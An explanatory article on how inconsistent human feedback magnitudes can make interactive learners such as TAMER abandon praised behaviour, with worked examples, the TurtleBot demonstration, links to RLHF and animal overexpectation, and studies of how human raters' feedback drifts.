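# Unlearning caused by inconsistent feedback magnitudes across training sessions

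## What kind of unlearning is this, and which learners can suffer it?

A person trains a robot to stay still near a ball and praises it lavishly whenever it does. Later, the person praises it only mildly for staying still, and the robot moves off.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced this result on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot. The robot ran TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method in which the learner predicts how much approval each action will earn and takes the action with the highest prediction. The mild praise fell short of the prediction, so it lowered the robot's prediction for staying. Unlearning, or reversal, here means the loss of a learned behaviour because later feedback, though still approving, was weaker than the earlier feedback or came on a different scale.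 It can arise wherever people train a machine with numeric feedback over more than one session. A session is a stretch of training in which the source and scale of the feedback stay roughly constant. Language models also learn from numeric scores whose scale can shift, which raises the question of whether they can unlearn behaviour in the same way.

### States, actions and advantages

Suppose a robot can either stay still or roll forward, and a trainer gives it feedback with a slider. The state is whatever the robot observes that bears on its choice, which here is whether a ball is in view. A policy is the rule or probability distribution by which the robot chooses an action. For instance, when a ball is in view, it might stay still half the time and roll forward the other half. Feedback is the number the trainer sends after an action. It has a sign and a magnitude, which is its size regardless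 of sign. The zero point of the scale is the value that means neither good nor bad. In one experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues gave people a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

Suppose the trainer prefers staying and gives it 10, and gives 2 for rolling forward, which is tolerable but worse. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves by trial and reward, has standard names for what follows from such numbers. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, with distant rewards usually counting for less. The state value V(s) is the average of those action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If each choice stands alone, with no later consequences, Q is simply the trainer's number, and the half-and-half policy has a value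 of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Staying has an advantage of +4 and rolling forward one of −4.

An action's advantage depends on the learner's current habits. If the robot improves until it stays nine times in ten, the state value rises to 9.2 and the advantage of staying shrinks to 0.8, although the trainer likes staying as much as before. MacGlashan and colleagues show that, in general, an action's advantage approaches zero as its probability approaches one. A trainer whose numbers mean "better than usual" will therefore send smaller and smaller numbers as the robot improves.

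### A quantity to predict, or a push

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) sorts learning methods by whether they treat a trainer's number as a reward, a value or an advantage. Whether the reversal happens depends more on the arithmetic the learner does with that number.

A learner can try to predict the feedback it will receive. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the paper that sets out TAMER, Knox and Stone (2009) write H(s, a) for the trainer's feedback and Ĥ(s, a) for the learner's estimate of it. When a number h arrives, the learner computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and moves its estimate part of the way towards h. If the estimate for staying is 10 and the trainer sends 1, the error is −9 and the estimate falls. Feedback encourages an action only when it exceeds the prediction, so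 a 1 and a −1 both discourage staying if the learner expected 10. The learner skips the update when the feedback is exactly zero, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Alternatively, the learner can use the number as a push towards or away from the action it just took. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does this by treating the number as an advantage. It takes the policy change that would make the action more probable and multiplies it by the feedback. A 1 for staying makes staying more probable, though by less than a 10 would, and a zero changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, makes much the same distinction between TAMER's regression model and COACH's relative judgement.

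A reward-regression learner fits a prediction to the feedback and prefers the action with the highest prediction. This is the kind of learner that can drop a behaviour because of praise for it, since each update moves the prediction towards the latest feedback, and praise smaller than the prediction lowers it. Not every version of TAMER is vulnerable in this way. For a set of simulations, MacGlashan and colleagues give a simplified TAMER that adds a fraction of the feedback to a running total without subtracting a prediction, so positive feedback can only raise the total for the praised action.

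### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models learn from people less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, describes collecting data on human preferences, training a reward model on them, and then optimising the language model against that reward model. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the response is the action. People typically compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model, a network trained on these judgements, gives any new response a numeric score. Training then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Too much of this training produces text that scores well without being good, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimisation. Trainers commonly limit it with a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which penalises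 the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage. Training then maximises the average of score − β · log(π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF thus contains both uses of a number, since the reward model predicts judgements and the resulting score serves as a push on the policy. Developers can repeat the steps in rounds, and a new reward model's scores may differ from the old one's in spread or zero point.

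### What the reversal is not

Catastrophic forgetting is the most similar problem. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) defines it as the abrupt loss of an earlier task, A, while a network learns a later task, B, because training on B changes weights that mattered for A. The reversal doesn't require a second task. Feedback on a behaviour causes that same behaviour to disappear, and this can happen even in a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state, where training on one entry cannot change another. Both problems can occur together on a real robot. MacGlashan and colleagues first noticed that TAMER tended to forget old decisions after learning new ones. They suspected that feedback in similar situations was changing the predictions, and they built the mild-praise case to illustrate this.

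Measurements of forgetting in language models do not separate the two causes either. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count the test questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of post-training (the training that follows initial training on a huge body of text) and incorrectly after it. They found far less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) broaden the term to include any systematic drift that harms a model's capabilities, default behaviour or reliability. One 80-billion-parameter model that they trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test and lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness. A reversal would count as forgetting by their definition. But they studied training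 on worked examples and on direct comparisons, neither of which gives the model a separate numeric score, so the drift they measured must have had some other source, and a drop on such tests is not by itself evidence that feedback changed scale.

Machine unlearning is deliberate. In its classical form, according to *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers now overuse the term, somebody names a set of training data to delete, and the method succeeds if the model comes out like one retrained without those data. The data may be poisoned or mislabelled, or a user may withdraw permission (*Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, 2022). *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim more broadly, as removing a target's influence while preserving other capabilities. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve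 Alignment* (2025) proposes using deliberate unlearning in RLHF, to remove the influence of the training data behind unsatisfactory responses. In a reversal, nobody asks for a deletion. The behaviour is lost because somebody added data, the mild praise, and a perfect machine-unlearning method applied to that praise would restore it.

A learner that stops staying because its trainer now wants it to roll forward is working properly. Knox and Stone count it as a benefit of TAMER that people can teach whatever policy they prefer, "even changing the desired policy if they choose". In the reversal, by contrast, the trainer's ranking has not changed, and the trainer would still pick staying if asked to choose. But the learner receives only the number, and a drop from 10 to 1 looks the same whether the trainer no longer prefers staying or is merely giving less praise. Any remedy that makes a learner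 ignore smaller numbers therefore risks making it miss a real change of mind.

Readers may see this fault called "catastrophic", but MacGlashan and colleagues do not use the word. They write that the robot came to "unlearn" the rewarded behaviour, and an earlier version of their paper has "counter-intuitive unlearning". "Catastrophic" fits only because the behaviour changes abruptly. A robot that always takes the action with the highest prediction behaves the same while its estimate for staying falls from 10 to 2.1, but once the estimate drops below the 2 for rolling forward, it rolls forward every time. "Catastrophic unlearning" also has a separate technical meaning. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, use it for a model that performs considerably worse after a deliberate deletion than a retrained model would.

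### Three kinds of inconsistency

Feedback can be inconsistent without any change in magnitude. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues in which the trainer could send only +0.5 or −0.5, and the learned policies still got worse when the feedback became inconsistent. When the numbers do change between sessions, the change can multiply them all by the same positive factor (a change of scale), add the same amount to them all (a change of zero point), or alter the feedback for only some actions.

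Knox and Stone supply the test for whether such a change matters to a learner that always takes the action with the highest prediction. Its estimates can be wrong in every particular and still produce the right policy, so long as they put the actions in the same order as the trainer does. Applied to the robot, with time for the learner to refit both of its estimates, the test gives this:

| The trainer's numbers | Staying | Rolling forward | The robot's choice |
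|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 10 | 2 | Stay |
| Change of scale: everything divided by ten | 1 | 0.2 | Stay |
| Change of zero point: everything lowered by five | 5 | −3 | Stay |
| Change for some actions: only staying divided by ten | 1 | 2 | Roll forward |

The test applies only to that way of choosing. Some learners instead use softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its predicted reward. In the simplest version of softmax, the robot stays more than 99.9% of the time with the first-session numbers, but only 69% of the time when they are all divided by ten, even though the order of the actions is unchanged.

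If a learner treats feedback as a push toward or away from an action, changing the scale alters only the size of its steps, but changing the zero point can reverse their direction. Lowering all feedback by five turns the 2 for rolling forward into a push away from it, which happens to be what the trainer wants, but lowering it by eleven would also turn praise for staying into a push away from staying. Over many actions drawn from the policy, an offset common to all of them cancels on average, since the convergence result that MacGlashan and colleagues use allows subtracting any amount that does not depend on the action, though single steps can still go the wrong way. A lasting change to the feedback for only some actions can also mislead this learner. If rolling forward keeps earning 2 while staying earns 1, the learner will eventually favor rolling forward.

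The table makes the reward-regression learner look better than it should in one respect, because it assumes that both estimates have already adjusted to the new numbers. The robot receives feedback only for actions it takes. Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest prediction gave enough exploration in their tasks, but a robot that follows that rule will begin the second session by staying repeatedly. Each time, the new, smaller number lowers the estimate for staying, while the estimate for rolling forward remains at 2. Even if the trainer has divided every number by ten, the robot will end up comparing this session's feedback for staying with last session's feedback for rolling forward.

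## How can praise make a learner abandon the praised behaviour?

Whether this comparison of new and old feedback leads to a reversal depends on how TAMER's calculation proceeds from one piece of feedback to the next.

### The TAMER loop

Knox and Stone set the method out as a loop that runs once per time step:

1. Collect h, the trainer's feedback since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, find the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action just taken, and use it to correct the model that makes the predictions.
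3. Observe the new state and predict the feedback for each available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction, wait for the next step, and start again.

They leave the choice of model to the designer. The simplest is a table with one entry for each action in each state, and the correction then becomes

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

where α, the step size, is a fraction between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, each piece of feedback moves the prediction halfway towards h.

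The robot chooses each action using only the feedback it predicts for that action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, justify this by assuming that a person who judges an action has already considered its long-term effects. The trainer's number can then be treated as a full judgement of the action, so the learner avoids the hard problem of tracing a distant reward back to its cause. As a result, everything the robot has learned about an action in a given state is also reduced to one number on the trainer's scale.

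TAMER skips the correction when h is zero, so a trainer can stop giving feedback to a well-trained robot without harming it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) gives the same rule. Most of the people who trained Knox and Stone's Tetris players had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. From the sixth game on, most of the agents ran on a fixed policy.

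Absent-minded praise can keep lowering the robot's prediction of the feedback it will get for staying. Suppose that prediction is 4. Praise of 1 gives an error of −3, and praise of 0.01 gives an error of −3.99. Fainter praise therefore lowers the prediction more, but zero praise is the same as silence and leaves it at 4. Strong praise raises the prediction, so later praise must be stronger to avoid lowering it.

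### How many weak praises it takes

Suppose the trainer now gives staying the same feedback h every time. Each correction removes a fraction α of the gap between the prediction and h, so a fraction 1 − α of the gap remains. If the prediction starts at Ĥ₀, then after n pieces of feedback it is

Ĥₙ = h + (1 − α)ⁿ(Ĥ₀ − h)

When Ĥ₀ is above h, the prediction falls towards h but never below it. The robot changes its behaviour once the prediction falls below the prediction for another action, which can happen only if h is also below that action's prediction.

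Suppose a robot predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 2 for rolling forward, the trainer now gives weak praise worth 1, and α = 0.5. The first praise lowers the prediction for staying to 2.5, which is still the highest, so the robot stays and the trainer sees nothing wrong. The second lowers it to 1.75, and the robot rolls forward. A scolding of −1 would have lowered the prediction to 1.5 and changed the robot's choice immediately. In this example, mild praise therefore has the same effect as a scolding, but takes one more step. Praise of 1.9 would take five repetitions to change the choice. Praise of 2.5 would never change it, even though it is also weaker than the robot's earlier praise.

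A smaller step size delays the switch. With α = 0.1, it takes eleven praises of 1 instead of two. But a long history of strong praise gives hardly any protection. If the table starts at zero and α = 0.5, six praises of 4 bring the prediction to 3.94, and sixty bring it to almost exactly 4. In both cases, two praises of 1 then cause the switch.

Early in training, the same weak praise can help. Knox and Stone point out that with small update steps and little feedback, the learner's predictions may never reach the values the trainer actually gives. If the trainer has been giving 4 for staying but the prediction has only climbed to 0.8, praise of 1 still raises it. The risk of unlearning therefore grows as the predictions become more accurate.

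### Why only the best action loses ground

The robot can recover from a change of scale, though it makes mistakes on the way. Suppose the trainer starts giving staying 1 instead of 4 and rolling forward 0.5 instead of 2. With α = 0.5, and with the trainer responding to every action, the robot goes through these steps:

| Step | Action taken | Feedback | Prediction for staying | Prediction for rolling forward |
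|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | Stay | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Stay | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | Roll forward | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Stay | 1 | 1.375 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Stay | 1 | 1.188 | 1.25 |
| 6 | Roll forward | 0.5 | 1.188 | 0.875 |
| 7 | Stay | 1 | 1.094 | 0.875 |

After the seventh step, the prediction for staying cannot fall below 1, so the robot stays from then on. The change of scale has caused two mistakes. If the robot had tried both actions equally often, it would have adjusted to the new scale without ever ranking them wrongly, because after any equal number of corrections the prediction for staying would be exactly twice the prediction for rolling forward.

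The recovery depends on the trainer responding when the robot rolls forward. If the trainer says nothing, the prediction for rolling forward stays at 2 and the robot keeps rolling. Under silence, the robot repeats whichever action has the highest prediction, which is the good habit before the reversal and the bad one afterwards. A scolding of −1 corrects the robot faster than faint praise does, because it lowers the prediction for rolling forward from 2 to 0.5, which is below any prediction that praise of 1 can produce for staying.

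TAMER is deliberately designed to always take the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone argue that a good trainer will punish an unwanted action until its prediction drops below another's, and the robot will then try something new. According to Knox and colleagues, almost all TAMER agents chose actions this way by 2013. Weak praise accidentally causes the same switch when it lowers the current action's prediction below another's, because the program compares only the predictions.

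Praise can make a learner abandon the praised action only if another action also has a positive prediction. If the learner's table of predictions starts at zero and the trainer praises the right action and scolds all the wrong ones, no wrong action's prediction ever rises above zero, so praise of any size keeps the right action ahead. Another action can have a positive prediction either because the trainer has praised it as tolerable in the same state or because praise for it in a different state has carried over.

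### The TurtleBot demonstration

In the demonstration by MacGlashan and colleagues, the trainer praised the competing action in a different state. Their TurtleBot had a camera and chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, or do nothing. The trainer wanted it to stay still whenever a pink ball was in view, and to move forward when only a cylinder with an orange top was in view.

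The trainer first showed the robot only the ball and gave it many rapid rewards for staying, which added up to a large signal. The trainer then showed it only the cylinder and taught it to move forward. When both objects appeared together, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once, and it moved forward. MacGlashan and colleagues explain that the single reward lowered the robot's target for staying below its value for moving forward.

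The robot predicted feedback using a linear function of image features rather than a separate table entry for each scene. Each action had a weight for each feature, and the program added up the weights of the features present in the image. A linear model can predict feedback in new scenes, which is why the robot stayed when both objects first appeared. But a correction in one scene also changes the predictions in others.

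A small model with invented numbers shows the effect. It has two features, one for the ball and one for the cylinder, each equal to 1 when its object is in view and 0 otherwise. After the first two lessons, staying has a weight of 4 on the ball and 0 on the cylinder, while moving forward has a weight of 0 on the ball and 2 on the cylinder. With both objects in view, the model predicts 4 for staying and 2 for moving forward, so the robot stays.

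The trainer now gives a single +1. The error is 1 − 4 = −3. In Knox and Stone's rule for linear models, each weight changes by the step size times the error times the feature's value. With α = 0.5, that is −1.5 for each object in view. Staying's weight on the ball falls from 4 to 2.5 and its weight on the cylinder from 0 to −1.5. The predictions change as follows:

| In view | Staying, before | Staying, after | Moving forward |
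|---|---|---|---|
| Ball only | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Cylinder only | 0 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The robot now moves forward in the scene where it was just praised for staying, but still behaves correctly in the other two. This took two praises in the table version but takes only one here, because the update changes both weights and the two changes add up. With three features in view and the same step size, the prediction would overshoot the feedback and reach −0.5, so a model with many features needs a smaller step.

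### Where the size of the praise came from

The trainer in this experiment gave the robot feedback through a Nintendo Wii controller that sent only +1, +4 or −1, so the "large" praise was large because the presses came quickly. Li, Hung and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for Tetris in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, where each press counts as 1 or −1 and repeated presses strengthen the signal. A trainer who presses the same button less often sends weaker praise, even if the intention is the same.

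How much this changes the predictions depends on how the program assigns credit. People cannot judge 33-millisecond actions one by one, so MacGlashan and colleagues used a version of TAMER that spreads each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. That window covers about 18 actions, so a press of +1 adds roughly 0.055 to the feedback recorded for each. If the trainer presses five times a second, every action falls within the windows of three presses and receives about 0.165, rather than the 0.055 it would receive from a single press.

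A single press can also cause many corrections. If each of those 18 actions becomes a training example, and each example removes a tenth of the remaining gap, all 18 together remove 85% of it. The pressing rate and step size are illustrative, but this may be why one press was enough to turn the robot around.

Knox and Stone's original scheme for fast tasks would probably have avoided the problem. It compares each piece of feedback, undivided, with the prediction for a weighted blend of the recent actions. Presses in separate time steps each count as 1, however fast they come, so rapid pressing makes the robot learn sooner without raising the value its prediction approaches. A later single press of +1 would then roughly match the prediction for staying. However, a trainer who switched from the +4 button to the +1 button could still cause a reversal.

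### How strong the robot evidence is

MacGlashan and colleagues call their robot results qualitative, and one co-author did all the training. They report that TAMER "consistently" unlearned the behaviour in this purpose-built scenario, but don't give the number of trials or the robot's predictions.

The evidence from a robot is less artificial but harder to interpret. A task called "alternate" required the robot to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when near, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. After the cylinder lessons, the robot trained with TAMER had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course when it was time to go back there. Either weaker praise or catastrophic forgetting may have caused this. TAMER learned three simpler behaviours but also failed a task in which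 the trainer used the ball as a lure to guide the robot to the cylinder, for the separate reason that it cannot reward a long history of actions.

The style of training put TAMER at a disadvantage. In all of these tasks the trainer gave less praise as the robot improved, a strategy that MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to exploit. Tapering praise is close to the worst choice for TAMER, which subtracts its prediction from the feedback. A trainer who understood this update could have kept the praise constant or stopped giving feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* repeats that TAMER can forget learned behaviour, but cites this same study for it.

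Results were more favourable in an earlier project, in which Knox and colleagues used TAMER to teach Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot, five behaviours, including keeping a conversational distance and turning away from an object. Again, one author did all the training. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer misunderstood what the robot was sensing or doing. The most common cause was that the trainer hadn't noticed the robot's tracking system had lost the training object.

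Nexi's handset sent only +1 and −1, yet the maps of its learned predictions use scales that extend to 5 and beyond for most of the behaviours, so repeated presses must have added up there too. But Nexi's model differed from TurtleBot's in ways that should make reversals rarer. It kept separate examples for each action and predicted feedback by averaging the examples from the most similar states, using more of them as training went on. Knox and colleagues chose this partly to limit the influence of any single experience. The model also shrank the contribution of less similar states towards zero, so praise for moving forward in one place carried over only weakly to another.

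The update rule can produce the reversal whenever weak praise falls below the prediction for a rival action, so the robot experiments are not needed to establish that the reversal exists. The TurtleBot experiment shows that a working robot with typical TAMER settings can meet this condition. Neither project measured how often ordinary trainers cause it.

### The same arithmetic in animal learning

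Psychologists have used a similar rule since 1972 to explain how animals learn that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the strength V of each cue changes after a trial by

ΔV = k(λ − ΣV)

where k is a learning rate, λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. This is the same form of correction as in TAMER's linear model. The outcome plays the part of the feedback, and the summed strengths play the part of the prediction. TAMER adds a separate set of weights for each action.

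The model implies that a reward can weaken a response. Suppose an animal learns about two cues separately until each fully predicts the food, and then gets the same amount of food when both cues appear together. As Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) explain, the animal then expects about twice as much food as it gets, so both cues should lose strength until their combined prediction matches the actual amount. Psychologists call this the overexpectation effect. *Acquisition and Performance Accounts of the Overexpectation Effect* (2010) traces it to experiments by Kamin and Gaioni in 1974 and Kremer in 1978.

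Lattal and Nakajima, in *Overexpectation in appetitive pavlovian and instrumental conditioning*, found the effect in rats. They presented two previously rewarded cues together and gave the rats food. The rats then visited the food tray less often in response to one of those cues alone than to a rewarded cue left out of the joint training. A further experiment found the same effect in instrumental learning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does.

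The food did not get smaller in the joint training, so this is not a direct test of weaker praise. It is closer to a case where the features of two scenes add up. A linear TAMER learner should show the same effect even with a perfectly consistent trainer. If staying has a weight of 4 on each of two objects, the model predicts 8 when both are in view, and the usual feedback of 4 lowers both weights. With enough repetition, each weight falls to 2. The robot's prediction for staying near either object alone has then halved, although the trainer has always given 4.

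Psychologists disagree about whether the animals lose what they learned. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the associations themselves weaken. Others hold that the associations survive but the animal fails to express them. Under one such theory, the comparator hypothesis, the rule that turns learning into a response changes. If the second view is right, overexpectation resembles the reversal only in outward behaviour, because a TAMER table does not keep the old value. It stores a single number for each action in each state, and a correction that lowers the number overwrites it.

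### Keeping the old feedback

A learner can keep that record if it stores its feedback. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network, so that people could train an agent to play an Atari bowling game from screen images. After fifteen minutes of feedback, the agent outscored human players. The network still learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the trainer's number, and the agent still takes the action with the highest prediction. But the program keeps all past feedback. It corrects the network once when new feedback arrives, and makes further corrections at regular intervals using random samples of the stored feedback.

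Warnell and colleagues introduced the store to speed up learning, but it should also slow a reversal. Repeated training on stored examples pulls the prediction for an action towards the average of all its feedback, whereas the simple update pulls it towards the latest feedback. Suppose a trainer has given staying 4 ten times and now starts giving it 1, while rolling forward remains at 2. The average for staying falls below 2 only after 21 weak praises, whereas the prediction under the simple update falls below 2 after two, at α = 0.5. The correction from each new piece of feedback can still make the learner prefer rolling forward for a while, until training on the store restores its preference for staying.

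That protection also makes the robot slower to adapt when the trainer changes their mind. If the trainer now wants the robot to roll forward and scolds it with −1 each time it stays, the average takes seven scoldings to fall below 2, compared with only one under the simple update.

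## Do people's feedback magnitudes really change over time?

In 2009 Knox and Stone called human feedback "a moving target", which is why they wanted TAMER to adapt quickly. They thought it likely that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, "expecting more to get the same reinforcement", but they had not run an experiment to test this.

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) illustrates the idea with a person teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the person rewards the dog just for approaching the wall. Once the dog does that reliably, they give "fewer and less emphatic rewards" for approaching and save the larger ones for touching the wall. On this view, people reward improvement rather than absolute quality.

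Both papers therefore recommend a learning algorithm that can follow a changing trainer, such as the step-by-step corrections of TAMER's linear model. This works well while the dog is still learning. As praise for approaching the circle falls and praise for touching it rises, the order of the predictions changes as the trainer wants. The problem comes at the end of training, when the dog touches the circle every time and there is no better behaviour left to reward. If the trainer still keeps raising the standard, a learner that follows recent feedback will lower its prediction for the right behaviour.

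### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge a learner against its past behavior. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the person gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included praise and treats at one end and scolding and a mild electric shock at the other.

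Each person heard at the start that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. Training lasted three episodes. The dog's moves followed a fixed script, so the feedback had no effect on them, and in the third episode every dog took the roundabout route. The groups differed only in what they had seen in the first two episodes. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of the third:

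| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the same later step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The typical trainer praised the step if the dog had previously been bad and scolded the same step if the dog had been alright or good. So both the sign and the size of people's feedback depend on the learner's history. A trainer who was only losing interest would move the slider less, giving feedback closer to zero, but would have no reason to switch between praise and scolding. In this experiment the zero point moved, because trainers judged the roundabout route good for one dog and bad for another.

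The dog that stayed alright had the lowest average feedback, although the difference between it and the dog that got worse may be chance. This does not fit a simple rule of "better or worse than before", under which the dog that stayed alright should have earned about zero and the dog that got worse should have earned the least. Perhaps people grew impatient when they saw the detour a third time after scolding it in two episodes. Opinions also varied widely. In the group whose dog had improved, the mean is far below the median, so some people must have given strongly negative feedback.

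The experiment compared people who each saw only one history. Its results make it likely that a single trainer's numerical feedback would change as a learner improved, but the experiment did not follow any trainer through that change.

### Rating the same clips twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) at Tufts University did compare people's ratings with their own earlier ratings. They asked 90 crowdworkers to rate three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half chose between "good" and "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The second 100 of the 200 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order. Nobody told the workers this, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition.

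Workers who chose between good and bad gave a clip the same label both times in 76.3% of cases. Those who gave numbers repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time. Their second number was within one point of the first 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time, about the same as the good-or-bad group's 76.3%.

If these differences were random, they would mostly cancel out over a hundred clips. But 74 of the 90 workers had a noticeably different average in the second half, which Yu and colleagues defined as a change of more than half a point on the numeric scale or five percentage points in the share of clips labelled good. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A worker who switched about 24 labels in a hundred at random would pass the five-point threshold roughly a quarter of the time, but 33 of the 45 good-or-bad workers passed it. Yu and colleagues also ran a stricter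 statistical test on each person's two sets of ratings and found a significant difference for 27 of the 45 people who gave numbers and 15 of the 45 who chose between good and bad. Limiting people to two labels reduces the problem but does not remove it, because they can still change their standard for what counts as good.

The robot did the same things in both halves, so the workers cannot have been responding to any improvement. Most of them did not become stricter either, as average feedback rose for 48 people and fell for 26. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have expected a robot to do well at such a simple task.

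Differences between people were even larger. On average, a worker who gave numbers had a significantly different pattern of ratings from 84% of the others in the same group, compared with 58% in the good-or-bad group. Bringing in a new trainer therefore seems more likely to change the scale than keeping the same one for longer.

The whole task took about half an hour, so both "sessions" fell within one sitting. Yu and colleagues, who built a filter called STEADY to rescale such ratings, say they did not address changes over longer periods. The workers were also judging recordings, and someone teaching a robot might behave differently.

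### When fewer presses make weaker praise

Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether students gave feedback to a Tetris-playing program differently when they believed it was learning from them. They told 27 students that it was learning and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. Their main hypothesis was that the first group would cut back sharply once the program played reasonably well. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one.

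This experiment, like several others, measured how often people respond rather than how strongly. Frequency and strength are related when repeated presses add up, as they did in this Tetris program, which limited the total for each move to 4 in either direction. Suppose a trainer presses three times for a good move early on and once for an equally good move later. The program records a 3 and then a 1, and a TAMER learner lowers its prediction. Another trainer presses once for every good move at first, and later for only one good move in three. This trainer's pressing has slowed just as much, but each recorded number is still 1, and TAMER ignores moves that get no response.

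When a learner acts slowly enough for people to judge each action, pressing less often is a problem only if people give the same action fewer presses. The TurtleBot acted too fast for people to judge each action. Its program spread each press over many actions, so pressing less often could weaken the feedback for all of them.

The longest record of how often people respond comes from *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues. Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where hundreds of people met to chat. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and gestures such as a hug or a spank counted as smaller rewards or punishments. Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most users soon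 lost interest, and 218 of the 254 responded 20 times or fewer.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, although it was learning what its most active trainers liked. One of them, User M, enjoyed a word game called a roll call. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M 99% of the time, yet User M gave feedback less often. Isbell and colleagues explain such declines by saying that users got bored with things that had once amused them and that satisfied users saw no need to keep responding. Knox, Fasel and Stone cited Cobot as evidence for their conjecture, but Cobot mainly shows that people respond less often, which alone would not harm a TAMER learner.

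Cobot's logs show that people differ in how strongly they give feedback. The program added up repeated rewards for the same action. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports a total feedback magnitude of 607.63 over 594 occasions for User M, or about 1.02 each time, and 105.93 over 69 occasions for User S, or about 1.54. A learner that switched from User S to User M would receive feedback a third smaller, even if both were equally pleased. Cobot avoided this because it learned each user's preferences separately. The reported totals cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether either person's feedback weakened over time.

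In a second Tetris experiment, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether trainers give more feedback to a program that plays badly. They designed one version to choose worse moves whenever its trainer's recent feedback became sparse. Across all trainers, this made no significant difference to how often they responded. Among those whose programs learned to play well, the ten with the modified version responded more often than the sixteen with the normal version, but the evidence was weak. The wording of the instructions also seems to have mattered. Students responded less in the second experiment, which told them to press a key if they felt it necessary, than in the first, which told them to press one if the program had made a good or bad move.

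What trainers see on the screen also affects how much feedback they give. Li and colleagues had 51 people train a Tetris program over as many as seven days, and feedback declined as training went on. People who saw a graph of how uncertain the program was about its moves pressed the feedback buttons almost five times as much in total as people with no graph, and about 1.3 times as much per move. People who saw a graph of the program's scores pressed the buttons about 0.4 times as much per move as people with no graph, partly because they kept training for far longer. A redesigned screen could therefore change the feedback between sessions even if the trainer and the program stayed the same.

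### People who judge language models

The people who judge language-model outputs also work over days and in changing teams. Studies from 2026 tested their consistency in a few small tests. Most of these tests measure whether people repeat their judgements, which does not distinguish random variation from a steady drift in one direction.

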